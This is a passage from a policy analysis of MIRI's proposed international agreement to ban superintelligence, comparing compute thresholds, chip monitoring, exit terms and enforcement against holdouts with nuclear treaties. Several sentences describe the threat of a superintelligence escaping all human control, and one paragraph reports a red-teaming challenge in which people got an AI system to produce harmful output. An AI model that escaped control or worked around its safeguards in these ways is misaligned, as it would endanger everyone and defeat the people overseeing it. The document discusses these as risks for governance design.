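To train a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, open its data to supervised review and estimate the compute required. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the training in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. If the model began to show worrying abilities, the agreement's technical body could order a pause.

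MIRI would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that some models in wide use in 2025 had already exceeded. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ for its open-weight gpt-oss-120B. Belfield's chip agreement would regulate training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold a hundred times higher than MIRI's.

MIRI says it set the limit so low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods make models of a given size more capable each year. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for limits below the existing maximum, since it made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so it limits FLOP, which developers can estimate in advance.

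People could keep using existing models, including those above the limit. MIRI considers it impossible to stop this use once a model's weights are public. The limit on further training is lower to prevent large improvements to these models.

### Why sixteen chips?

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Companies with large data centres could keep their chips where they were. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

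The number 16 also fits the training limits. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and MIRI assumes that a training run would make use of half of them. That leaves about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ for 16 chips. At that rate, 10²² operations take about 630,000 seconds, a little over a week. Reaching 10²⁴ takes a hundred times as long, or two years. The same arithmetic gives the times for other clusters:

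| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years |
| 16 | 1 week | 10 weeks | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 3 hours |

Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could break the approval rule in about a week, so limiting the size of unmonitored clusters cannot enforce that rule by itself. MIRI accepts this because models trained with 10²² FLOP have so far appeared harmless. The size limit protects the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP better, because a secret project would need two years to reach it.

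The limit on further training would be easier to break. The same 16 chips would pass 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks, and the owner could start from a downloaded model far more capable than anything 16 chips could produce from scratch. The agreement also caps the chips' memory, but many open-weight models would fit within it.

Developers could also evade the rules by combining clusters. Ten groups of 16 chips working together would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten weeks. The agreement therefore treats chips that share a workload as one cluster, wherever they are, and restricts research into training across scattered sites.

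MIRI wants continuous on-site monitoring of declared data centres because one with 100,000 chips could be used to break the ban in an afternoon. Inspectors who visited every few months would arrive far too late.

Governments would have 120 days to find and declare every cluster above the limit, but MIRI does not expect them to meet that deadline. In its timetable, authorities register clusters of 10,000 chips or more on the first day, clusters of 100 by day 100, and clusters of about 16 only in the second year. The smallest clusters, which are the hardest to find, would therefore stay outside the system for many months after the deadline.

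### Research and permitted uses

Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, so that better methods don't undo the compute limits. It also restricts designing more powerful or efficient AI chips and improving how they are made. The technical body would decide which research governments must ban and which they need only monitor. Nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish banned research.

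MIRI concedes that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but sees no other way to prevent superintelligence. Its main precedent for such restrictions is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment someone creates it, even in private. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Publishing a better way to train AI could raise the same constitutional question, and AI researchers are used to publishing far more freely than weapons scientists.

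Companies could still run existing services such as ChatGPT. Work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks would stay legal, and the technical body could exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests from the training limits. Members would normally get approval to buy chips from one another, but no article requires anyone to supply chips, models or money to poorer members. The agreement therefore offers less than Article IV of the NPT, which commits its parties to exchange equipment and know-how.

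### How the two versions differ

| Subject | Book version | Later report |
|---|---|---|
| Governing body | New agency with a 15-seat council | Council that starts with the United States and China |
| Runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Silence for 30 days counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors must approve |
| Training techniques in those runs | No approved list | Approved list only |
| Restricted research | Any gain in frontier capability or efficiency | Significant gains in general-purpose AI |
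| Amendments | Any party can block them | The council decides |

The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* restricted all research into AI approaches other than machine learning. MIRI's later report restricts such research only if it would materially advance superintelligence or undermine monitoring.

The report's approval rules are stricter than the book's. The book version let a training run go ahead if the agency failed to reply, although the agency could give itself more time. Under the report, a run can't go ahead if even one inspector fails to respond. The requirement would reach well beyond the leading companies, because 16 chips can complete a run of 10²² FLOP in only about a week. A university in India or Brazil could need written permission from both the US and Chinese governments to train a fairly small model.

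The versions also give governments different advice about how to begin. In the book version, MIRI recommended against starting with smaller steps that left AI development running. The report acknowledges that the political will for a full agreement does not exist and sketches a gradual route in six stages:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and they start tracking chips.
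2. They open secure channels between senior officials, give notice of large training runs and exchange confidential lists of their most consequential systems.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments and researchers work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. The world applies the solutions and builds superintelligence safely.

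MIRI presents this as one possible path, not a recommendation. The AI dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 would fit its early stages. But MIRI also argues that delay makes an agreement harder to enforce, because chips spread and training gets cheaper. If the two governments spend a long time building confidence, the limits may no longer work by the time they are ready to sign.

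### How the ban would end

MIRI's agreement has no end date. MIRI suggests that governments might lift the restrictions after researchers had built a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Experts would also have to agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to develop advanced AI, and they might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. This could take decades, and MIRI doubts that a five-year pause would be long enough.

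The fifteen articles contain none of these conditions. The parties would hold a review conference every three years, but the United States and China would both have to agree to any lasting change to the limits. Either country could therefore keep the ban in force after the danger had passed, or demand something in return for lifting it.

Miotti and Wasil would let their proposed agency lift the moratorium if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build superintelligence safely. The agency would also do the research, so it would be judging its own work.

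MIRI's agreement would be much harder to leave than the NPT. A state would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT and six under Miotti and Wasil's draft. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. MIRI points to North Korea, which left the NPT and went on developing nuclear weapons. But a government that has decided to leave has little reason to comply, and the United States or China could refuse. MIRI mentions a stronger option, in which each of those two countries could permanently shut off the other's clusters.

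Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares ways of loosening or ending such a ban. He assumes a compute limit similar to MIRI's, with China and NATO members as parties and some less advanced AI powers outside the treaty. He also reviews treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None specifies an achievement that would end the whole treaty. Their exit terms mainly cover what happens when a state wants to leave.

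Finke rates seven options on four criteria. Accuracy, which he considers most important, means that the condition reflects whether the danger has really fallen.

| Option | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Freedom left to states | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
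| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions set later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

No option is both highly accurate and easy to verify. Progress in safety matters most, but it is hard to design a convincing test of it. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Governments that raised the compute limit after the first result would have done so too early.

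His rating for an absence of incidents seems generous. As he points out, someone who wanted to keep the ban could cause incidents deliberately, and a period without incidents while models are limited is poor evidence about more powerful ones.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. At the start, the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for raising the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would then have to agree on these conditions. If they could not do so within five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. Finke borrows this approach from the Vienna Convention of 1985, under which governments committed to research on the ozone layer before accepting binding limits on emissions. Unlike those limits, his limits on AI would apply from the first day.

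Finke's plan differs from MIRI's mainly in what happens if governments disagree. MIRI's ban continues, so a country that wants to keep it can withhold consent to ending it. Under Finke's plan, a country that wants the ban to end can reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Companies that expected this could spend the fifth year preparing to race, a weakness Finke sees in fixed time limits. The NPT also began with a fixed term, but its 25 years gave members much longer to find out whether they wanted to keep it.

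Finke would let a state withdraw on four months' notice. He derives the figure from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The leading members need to be free of the limit before the data centre is ready. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre allowed 12 months for construction, but the fastest completed frontier facility took about four, so he chose four. That notice period is fairly short, ranking at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study. If no outside country could build frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

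MIRI's 12-month notice period gives the remaining members time to make sure that a departing state cannot race to build superintelligence. Finke's four-month period is instead meant to let a departing state start racing before an outsider catches up. His calculation also assumes a limit high enough that reaching it takes a frontier data centre. An outsider with 1,000 H100s in an existing building could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, long before a member that had just given notice was free to respond.

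## Should every state face the same ban?

MIRI's proposed training limit would apply equally to the United States, China, and countries that have never trained a frontier model. The NPT, by contrast, lets five states keep their nuclear weapons. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons forbid every member to develop or stockpile them. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk about a proposed AI treaty, cites the NPT and these conventions as precedents, and an AI treaty could follow either model.

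### The case for tiers

Great powers can join a tiered treaty more easily because they give up little, while a universal ban would require them to give up much more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists the loss of the American lead in AI among the drawbacks of MIRI's plan. Nuclear history suggests that such losses deter powerful states from joining. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, bans nuclear weapons for all its members, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

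A tiered treaty also has fewer states to restrain. The 1963 McNamara study named only eight likely new nuclear powers, although Asterisk reports that it expected many more to follow as weapons became cheaper. And a tiered treaty does not have to undo what leading states have already built, which may be impossible in AI once a model's weights are public.

The small number of states to restrain is a weaker argument for a two-tier treaty on AI than it was for one on nuclear weapons. The eight countries on McNamara's list did not have nuclear weapons, whereas the companies closest to superintelligence are mostly in the United States and China, the two countries most likely to be in the upper tier. Belfield thinks international governance can concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, but a treaty that exempted the United States and China would leave most of them free to keep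 developing superintelligence.

Tiered proposals deal with this by trusting the upper tier to build AI safely. Belfield would regulate the companies at home and eventually bring their largest training runs into a joint project of the United States and its allies. The research group Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* goes further and names nine founding countries, which do not include China. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches humans across all cognitive tasks. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

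### The hierarchy objection

States in the lower tier may resent their position, especially if they can never leave it. India has long refused to join the NPT, calling it discriminatory. An AI hierarchy could cause more resentment than the nuclear one. Nuclear weapons have almost no economic use, so a country can renounce them without giving up any industry, but renouncing frontier AI might cause it to fall behind in many industries.

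The resentment would probably also grow. Finke expects governments to revise their assessments of AI faster than those in other policy areas, and to prefer agreements that leave them a way out. He warns that a state is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty. A lower-tier government might accept its position while AI seemed to offer a modest commercial advantage and reject it a few years later.

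Another objection concerns safety. An American nuclear weapon is not normally a danger to Americans, but a misaligned superintelligence could endanger everyone, whichever state built it. If so, a tiered treaty would exempt the states most likely to cause the disaster.

The case for tiers, with different rules for different states, depends on which danger a government fears most. If it mainly fears misuse, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon, then it matters who has the technology, and tiers make sense. They also make sense to someone who thinks a superintelligence under Beijing's control would be far worse than one under Washington's. But anyone who expects a superintelligence to escape all human control has little reason to prefer one builder to another.

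### Was the NPT a cartel?

Some sceptics of an AI treaty see the NPT as a cartel. The five nuclear-weapon states, which are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council, already had the bomb and wanted to stop other states from getting it. On this view, the treaty worked because it did not require the great powers to give up anything important, and their failure to disarm shows that it could not have made them do so. A ban on superintelligence would require the kind of sacrifice from them that the NPT avoided.

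The cartel argument explains the behaviour of the United States and the Soviet Union fairly well. It explains less well why France and China stayed out for more than two decades, or why so many non-nuclear countries joined a cartel that excluded them. The countries without the bomb wanted assurance about their neighbours, and a universal ban could offer the same assurance.

Supporters of a ban reply that great powers have an interest in not building superintelligence, because they want to survive. Every government, even one that secretly planned to build it, would want the others to obey the ban, and the nuclear powers had little more in common than that.

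The reply shows why great powers might sign a universal ban, but not why they would comply with it. The United States could sign the NPT and comply without changing its plans. Under a universal ban, a government planning to cheat would have as much reason to sign as an honest one, so inspections inside the great powers would matter far more than under the NPT.

Fear alone may not be enough either. Finke argues that governments accepted the IAEA's unprecedented inspections because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Yet fear of nuclear war did not persuade the five nuclear-weapon states to give up their own weapons.

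### Cheating when the limit is zero

The sceptics also argue that a stricter limit gives a cheater a larger advantage. If two rivals agree to keep 1,000 warheads each and one secretly builds up to 1,800, the cheater gains little, because its rival can still retaliate with 1,000. If they agree on zero and one secretly builds 800, the cheater has the same number of extra warheads but may be able to dominate the other. This helps explain why American and Russian arms treaties have set fairly high limits.

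The NPT also allows most of its members no nuclear weapons, but a member that cheats still faces the arsenals of the recognised nuclear powers. North Korea's bomb protects it from invasion and gives it little else. Under a universal ban on superintelligence, no government would have a superintelligence to counter a cheater's. Some supporters of a ban have conceded that this is a real difficulty.

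The warhead example assumes that the weapon obeys its owner. A superintelligence might not, so a government that builds one has to weigh the benefits of victory against the risk of being destroyed itself. MIRI reports that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. Suppose a government thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling a superintelligence and that everyone would die otherwise. If everyone else is complying, this government should cheat only if it considers extinction less than nine times as bad as victory is good. If the risk were 50 percent, it should cheat only if it considers extinction less bad than victory is good. If the risk were 1 percent, the threshold would be 99 times as bad.

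The danger to the builder therefore weakens the sceptics' argument only for governments that believe in the danger. The government that thinks the risk is lowest is the most likely to cheat, and one such government is enough to break the ban.

Suspicion weakens the restraint further. A government that thinks a rival is secretly building superintelligence still faces the risk of that project if it complies, and it gives up its own chance of winning. MIRI accepts that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

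MIRI's plan reduces the rewards for small violations because it does not ban all AI. Belfield puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times MIRI's ceiling for new models. Companies could keep running existing models of that size. A state that secretly trained a model slightly above the ceiling would probably gain little over rivals that already had stronger ones, much like the cheater with 1,800 warheads. Only a violation that led to superintelligence would resemble the move from 0 to 800 warheads.

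### The tiers inside a universal ban

MIRI's agreement bans superintelligence for all parties equally but gives them very different powers. An Executive Council governs the agreement, and its only initial members are the United States and China, an arrangement MIRI describes as "perhaps ultimately" permanent. Both members must agree before the Council can act, and either can veto decisions by the agreement's technical body.

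| Subject | United States and China | Other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Amendments | Both must agree | May send recommendations |
| Training runs that need approval | Either can refuse any run | Need approval from both |
| Short-notice inspections | Either can block any inspection | May request one |
| Transfers of chipmaking equipment | Either can block any transfer | Need approval from both |
| Information from monitoring | Receive all of it | Have no such guarantee |
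| Regular budget | Pay all of it | Pay nothing |

The two countries would also supply the auditors stationed in high-risk organisations and interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would have an even weaker position, with duties but no formal say. MIRI suggests that Taiwan accept inspections and declare itself bound without joining, as it does with the NPT.

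The agreement would reserve supervised chips for parties, and it would also treat states differently depending on what they already have. States whose companies already had strong models could keep using them, while a newcomer could not train an equivalent. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is ten times the agreement's ceiling. Anyone can download the open-weight models, but the owners of closed ones would keep an advantage that the agreement prevented others from matching.

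Inspections would vary too. Governments could give foreign inspectors less access to military and intelligence data centres and rely more on automated monitoring there. That would mostly benefit countries with large military computing systems. MIRI acknowledges that different rules for different sites could weaken the agreement if governments see the differences as unfair.

### Could other states accept these differences?

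The rule about chips is the easiest to defend, since any state could gain the right to supervised chips by joining. The advantage of owning closed models is harder to justify, though the owners could reduce the unfairness by promising other parties access on equal terms. MIRI's agreement does not require them to make that promise.

The Council's power to amend the agreement is the hardest to defend. The Council may revise the agreement only to achieve the agreement's purposes, but it also decides what those purposes require. The United States and China could agree to raise the training limit for their joint project but not for anyone else. A party that objected could leave, but would have to give up its large chip clusters. The NPT is more equal in this respect because its five nuclear-weapon states can block an amendment but cannot pass one without a majority of all the parties.

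MIRI justifies the two countries' role by arguing that they lead in AI, that no agreement can work without them, and that the agreement is more flexible when fewer governments must approve changes. It expects that other powerful states might join the Council but sets no criteria for admitting them. MIRI also compares the Council to the IAEA's governing board, but that board has 35 members.

MIRI's earlier draft treaty, in If Anyone Builds It, divided power more evenly. Its council had five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for elected members. Most decisions needed only a majority, so the elected members could outvote the great powers. All parties would also meet at least once a year to set policy, with one vote each. Smaller states would find this much easier to accept, but the United States and China would probably find it harder.

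The need for speed is not a decisive argument for the Council, because under both versions the head of the technical staff could change the training limits immediately in an emergency. The change would last for 30 days without the council's approval, so permanent amendments could follow a slower and fairer procedure. One compromise would copy the NPT by keeping the American and Chinese vetoes while also requiring a majority of all parties.

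### What equal bans have achieved

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that great powers will accept the same ban as everyone else. It has 193 parties, slightly more than the NPT, and no class of recognised chemical-weapon states. Its members have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. Its rules for short-notice inspections are also more equal than those in MIRI's proposed agreement. When a member requests an inspection, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it, so no single country has a veto.

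The success of the chemical weapons ban counts against the idea that great powers join only cartels, but it does less to answer the argument that a total ban leaves states exposed to cheaters. The United States and Russia could give up chemical weapons while keeping nuclear ones, so a cheater would still have faced retaliation. A state that gave up superintelligence could not count on having anything comparable in reserve.

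The Biological Weapons Convention is a more worrying precedent. It also binds all its members equally, but it has no inspectorate, and its members have strengthened it mainly through non-binding measures. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a large secret weapons programme. Some of the diseases it worked on, including smallpox, could have spread back to the Soviet population. This danger did not deter the Soviet leadership, perhaps because a germ in a laboratory seems controllable until someone releases it. A government might likewise believe it could control a superintelligence running in a closed data centre.

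## Could an AI treaty survive states that stay outside it?

Even a treaty that treats all its members equally cannot bind a state that refuses to join. The NPT has survived with four nuclear-armed states outside it: India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The other members have never legally recognised North Korea's 2003 withdrawal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. Whether an AI treaty could survive with states outside it depends on how much damage one of them could do.

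### How the nuclear regime lived with its holdouts

The United States quietly accepted Israel's bomb. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) reconstructs the decision from declassified documents. By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel was about to become a nuclear power, and some, including Defence Secretary Melvin Laird, wanted to prevent it. President Richard Nixon refused to use fighter jet deliveries as leverage. No record of his meeting with Prime Minister Golda Meir that September is available, but later documents suggest that she promised not to test a weapon or declare that Israel had one. The White House then stopped pressing Israel. Five months later Israel's ambassador told Washington that his country did not intend to sign the NPT.

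When India and Pakistan openly tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, American law required sanctions. The United States cut off most aid, arms sales and government-backed credit, and opposed loans to both countries from international lenders. The sanctions weakened quickly, as Rennack (2002) describes in *India and Pakistan*. Within two months Congress had exempted farm credits so that American farmers could keep selling wheat to Pakistan. President George W. Bush lifted the remaining sanctions on 22 September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. The Arms Control Association reported that India's finance minister said the sanctions "had no meaning" for the economy, apart from some defence supplies.

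In 2008 India regained access to nuclear trade while keeping its weapons and staying outside the NPT. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group had required inspections of all nuclear facilities in any customer state other than the NPT's five recognised nuclear powers, which ruled India out. The group made an exception at Washington's request. *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps* (Squassoni, 2008) reports that India had promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to the IAEA, keep its moratorium on tests, control its exports, and not pass on enrichment or reprocessing technology. The suppliers did not agree to stop trading if India tested again. American law would have required US companies to stop, but their foreign competitors could have continued.

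North Korea got much harsher treatment, including UN sanctions after its first nuclear test in 2006, and kept building weapons. SIPRI estimates that it has about 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more.

The regime could tolerate all this because a new arsenal did not let its owner dominate other states. In May 2025, Pakistan's arsenal did not even stop India from attacking Pakistani air and missile bases, some of which probably had nuclear roles. Both sides then took steps to avoid escalation.

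Governments have sometimes used force to stop a nuclear programme. Israel bombed Iranian sites in 2025, after earlier strikes on Iraq and Syria, as the Council on Foreign Relations recounts. All three countries belonged to the NPT and none had a bomb, but nobody bombed the four holdouts to stop them from getting one.

### Why one holdout might be enough

MIRI's commentary on the first article of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* credits the NPT with limiting the number of nuclear states, but points out that India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan still got weapons. If even one country outside an AI agreement created a superintelligence, MIRI considers that "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange". The threat of retaliation can discourage a state from using a nuclear weapon, but it would not help against a superintelligence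 that escaped control, which could do its damage whatever its builder intended.

Sceptics of a ban argue that an AI treaty that worked as well as the NPT would not work well enough. The NPT counts as a success because the world has nine nuclear powers instead of dozens, but a ban on superintelligence that failed once could fail completely. Small risks also add up. If four capable holdouts each had an independent 1 percent chance per year of building a superintelligence, the chance that at least one would do so within 20 years would be about 55 percent.

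MIRI concludes that an AI agreement needs stronger enforcement than the NPT, while the sceptics conclude that a treaty of this kind is the wrong model. Both are right that a record like the NPT's would be inadequate against this danger, but that record is weak evidence of how well a treaty would work if its members believed that a single failure could kill them. The United States let Israel and India keep their nuclear weapons partly because it could tolerate the result.

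A holdout state could weaken a treaty long before it built anything dangerous. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the agreement, worries that researchers would move to holdouts and that members would secretly send forbidden work there. Companies outside the treaty could undercut those inside it, which would then lobby their governments not to join. If a holdout seemed close to superintelligence and members doubted they could stop it, they might abandon the treaty and join the race.

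International law might give members an excuse to leave. Finke notes that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. He thinks a likely example is a non-member gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. Drafters could weaken this excuse by planning for non-members in the treaty's text, since members could then hardly claim that the problem was unforeseen.

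### How much time a partial pause would buy

MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in "a couple of years". Finke puts China's lag in 2026 at about seven months, close to MIRI's six-month estimate.

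Both estimates measure how long others would need to reach the point where the leaders stopped. Getting from there to superintelligence would take more time, and nobody knows how much. Followers might also slow down once they had no leader to copy. Even so, MIRI thinks making superintelligence safe could take decades, and a couple of years is a small part of that. A long pause would therefore need either many more members or a way to hold back states outside the treaty.

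### Denial, sanctions and force

MIRI would first try to make joining worthwhile. It proposes giving members access to shared computing clusters and helping poorer countries with technology and costs, though no article of the proposed treaty requires this.

States that stayed out would have trouble getting chips. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and would need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips, which include the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Non-members could still rent chips in member countries under monitoring, though MIRI suggests that members could forbid this too. Members would also have to stop their own citizens from funding, teaching or carrying out banned research abroad. A researcher who moved to a non-member state to continue such work would risk arrest.

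The team expects a holdout's existing chips to wear out and become obsolete. It thinks an outsider would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art replacements if China, the United States and their close allies all joined. That seems right for most countries, but it would be much less true if China stayed out, because China already makes some capable AI chips.

If a holdout still seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could impose trade restrictions, freeze assets, deny visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. After that come what the agreement calls Protective Actions. These include sabotaging a project through its computers, seizing chips and destroying data centres by military force. The agreement sets several conditions:

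- Members must have credible evidence of a project, and must use force only as a last resort, except in emergencies.
- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must limit harm to civilians where practical.
- Nobody may use it as a pretext for regime change or for taking resources or territory.
- The acting state must publicly explain its purpose, its targets and what would make it stop.
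- It must stop once the coalition confirms that the dangerous work has ended, or once the target has verifiably given up or destroyed the chips.
- The Executive Council must review every action.

These conditions might be less strict in practice than on paper. Any member may act without the Council's advance approval. Because the Council needs both the United States and China to agree, either country could probably block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

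The standard of evidence is also low in one respect, because the agreement treats unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A country that never accepted those limits could therefore become a target for training a model no bigger than several that people were already using in 2025. The proportionality rule should prevent an attack over something so minor, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether the rule allowed it.

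### Would a holdout want to build it?

MIRI hopes force will rarely be necessary. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments that understood the danger would want to join a ban and help enforce it, because their leaders do not want to die either. Even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons against its enemies.

On this view, people who expect a country to defect are imagining a leader who sees a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Such a leader might gamble, but would be wrong about the odds. The threat of attack could still deter this leader. If the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all made clear that they would treat a superintelligence project as a threat to their survival, even a leader who disagreed with them would probably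 not want to confront them.

The comparison with North Korea supports the opposite conclusion. North Korea built nuclear weapons and has refrained from using them, but MIRI considers building superintelligence to be the fatal step.

Governments that find the danger most convincing will tend to join, so the holdouts are likely to be those that find it least convincing. The argument about self-interest would therefore work best on countries that needed little persuading. Even the 10 percent risk of extinction that many experts estimate is much closer to the mistaken leader's odds than to MIRI's near-certainty. The threat of being stopped would have to be the main deterrent for the holdouts.

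### The trouble with force

MIRI bases its case for pre-emptive action on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether this covers an attack that is about to happen. Training an AI model is even further from an armed attack, since the builder may not intend to attack anyone. When Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a violation of the Charter.

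Members of an AI agreement could promise not to retaliate against one another for Protective Actions, as MIRI proposes. But a treaty cannot remove the rights of a state that never signed it, and the UN Charter takes precedence over other treaties. The Security Council could lawfully authorise force if none of its five permanent members vetoed it.

Force can also fail. The website cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, yet the United States and Israel were striking Iran again eight months later. An attacker can also choose the wrong target while sincerely believing that it has credible evidence. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 to stop it from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, but Iraq's nuclear programme had been dormant since the 1990s.

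Members would have less time to act than in the nuclear cases. Sanctions take months or years to have an effect, while a large cluster can finish a training run in weeks. Once a model exists, destroying the data centre may achieve little. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and that a model trained on 10,000 or more chips can run on a few. Members would therefore be tempted to attack early, when the evidence was weakest.

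Attacking a nuclear-armed holdout could start a nuclear war, which the treaty's members fear almost as much as superintelligence. MIRI accepts that escalation could lead to war and considers it justified if the alternative is extinction. A government that put the risk of extinction at 10 percent, and thought the holdout's project would probably fail, might reasonably judge a strike more dangerous.

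### Which holdouts can members tolerate?

An AI treaty does not need every country to join. How many must join depends on the harm its members fear and how many AI chips the countries outside it have.

| Harm feared | Holdout with few chips | Holdout with enough chips for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, such as help with biological weapons | Tolerable while it cannot get a dangerous model from elsewhere | Tolerable if it prevents misuse and keeps the weights secure |
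| Military advantage | Tolerable | Tolerable while others can deter it |
| Loss of control | Tolerable for a time | Not tolerable |

India's exemption is most useful as a model for preventing misuse. India kept its nuclear weapons but promised not to spread the technology for making them. A state outside an AI treaty could similarly keep its models but agree to guard their weights and make the models refuse dangerous requests. If it published the weights of a model able to help terrorists, it would undo the restraint of every member. A lack of chips is only partial protection, because a country that could never train such a model might still run a leaked one.

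A state that stays outside the treaty to gain a military advantage is the case most like the nuclear precedent. Other states could deter it with the weapons they already have, and could tolerate a modest lead in AI much as they tolerate North Korea's nuclear arsenal. They could do neither if the lead became large enough to defeat their deterrents.

If the danger is loss of control, a holdout state's chips matter much more than its intentions. Barnett thinks pressure or the threat of force could manage a few uncooperative states, but that enough untracked chips in those states could make the regime unworkable. The risk depends on the absolute number of chips, because a holdout with 1 percent of the world's supply might still have enough for a dangerous training run.

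Suppose that training a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP today. At the rate MIRI assumes for an H100, 100,000 of them could do this in about four months. A state outside the treaty with 1,000 H100s could do only a hundredth of the work in that time. But better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given capability, by a factor of 3 to 60 each year according to the estimates Barnett cites. The state would therefore have to wait a little over four years at the lower rate, or just over one year at the higher rate, before it could train the model in four months.

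Those rates reflect leading companies doing research at full speed. The MIRI team expects that a rogue state with little computing power would need many years to make up for its lack of chips through research alone. That is plausible if treaty members stop their own research and the state cannot recruit their researchers. Members would then have time, but they would have to use it to bring the state into the treaty or to make superintelligence safe.

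The level of the members' own limit also matters. Few countries could build the frontier data centre needed to reach the limit Finke assumes, but many could exceed MIRI's much lower one. Members would start ahead because of their existing models, but the lower limit would stop them from training better ones, so many more countries could eventually overtake them. A low limit keeps members further from danger but requires more countries to join.

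North Korea has few advanced chips, so it would be a less urgent problem for an AI treaty than a friendly Gulf state that had filled a five-gigawatt data centre with them and then refused to join. The nuclear record and the recent relaxation of chip controls for the United Arab Emirates suggest that Washington would be much more lenient with the Gulf state.

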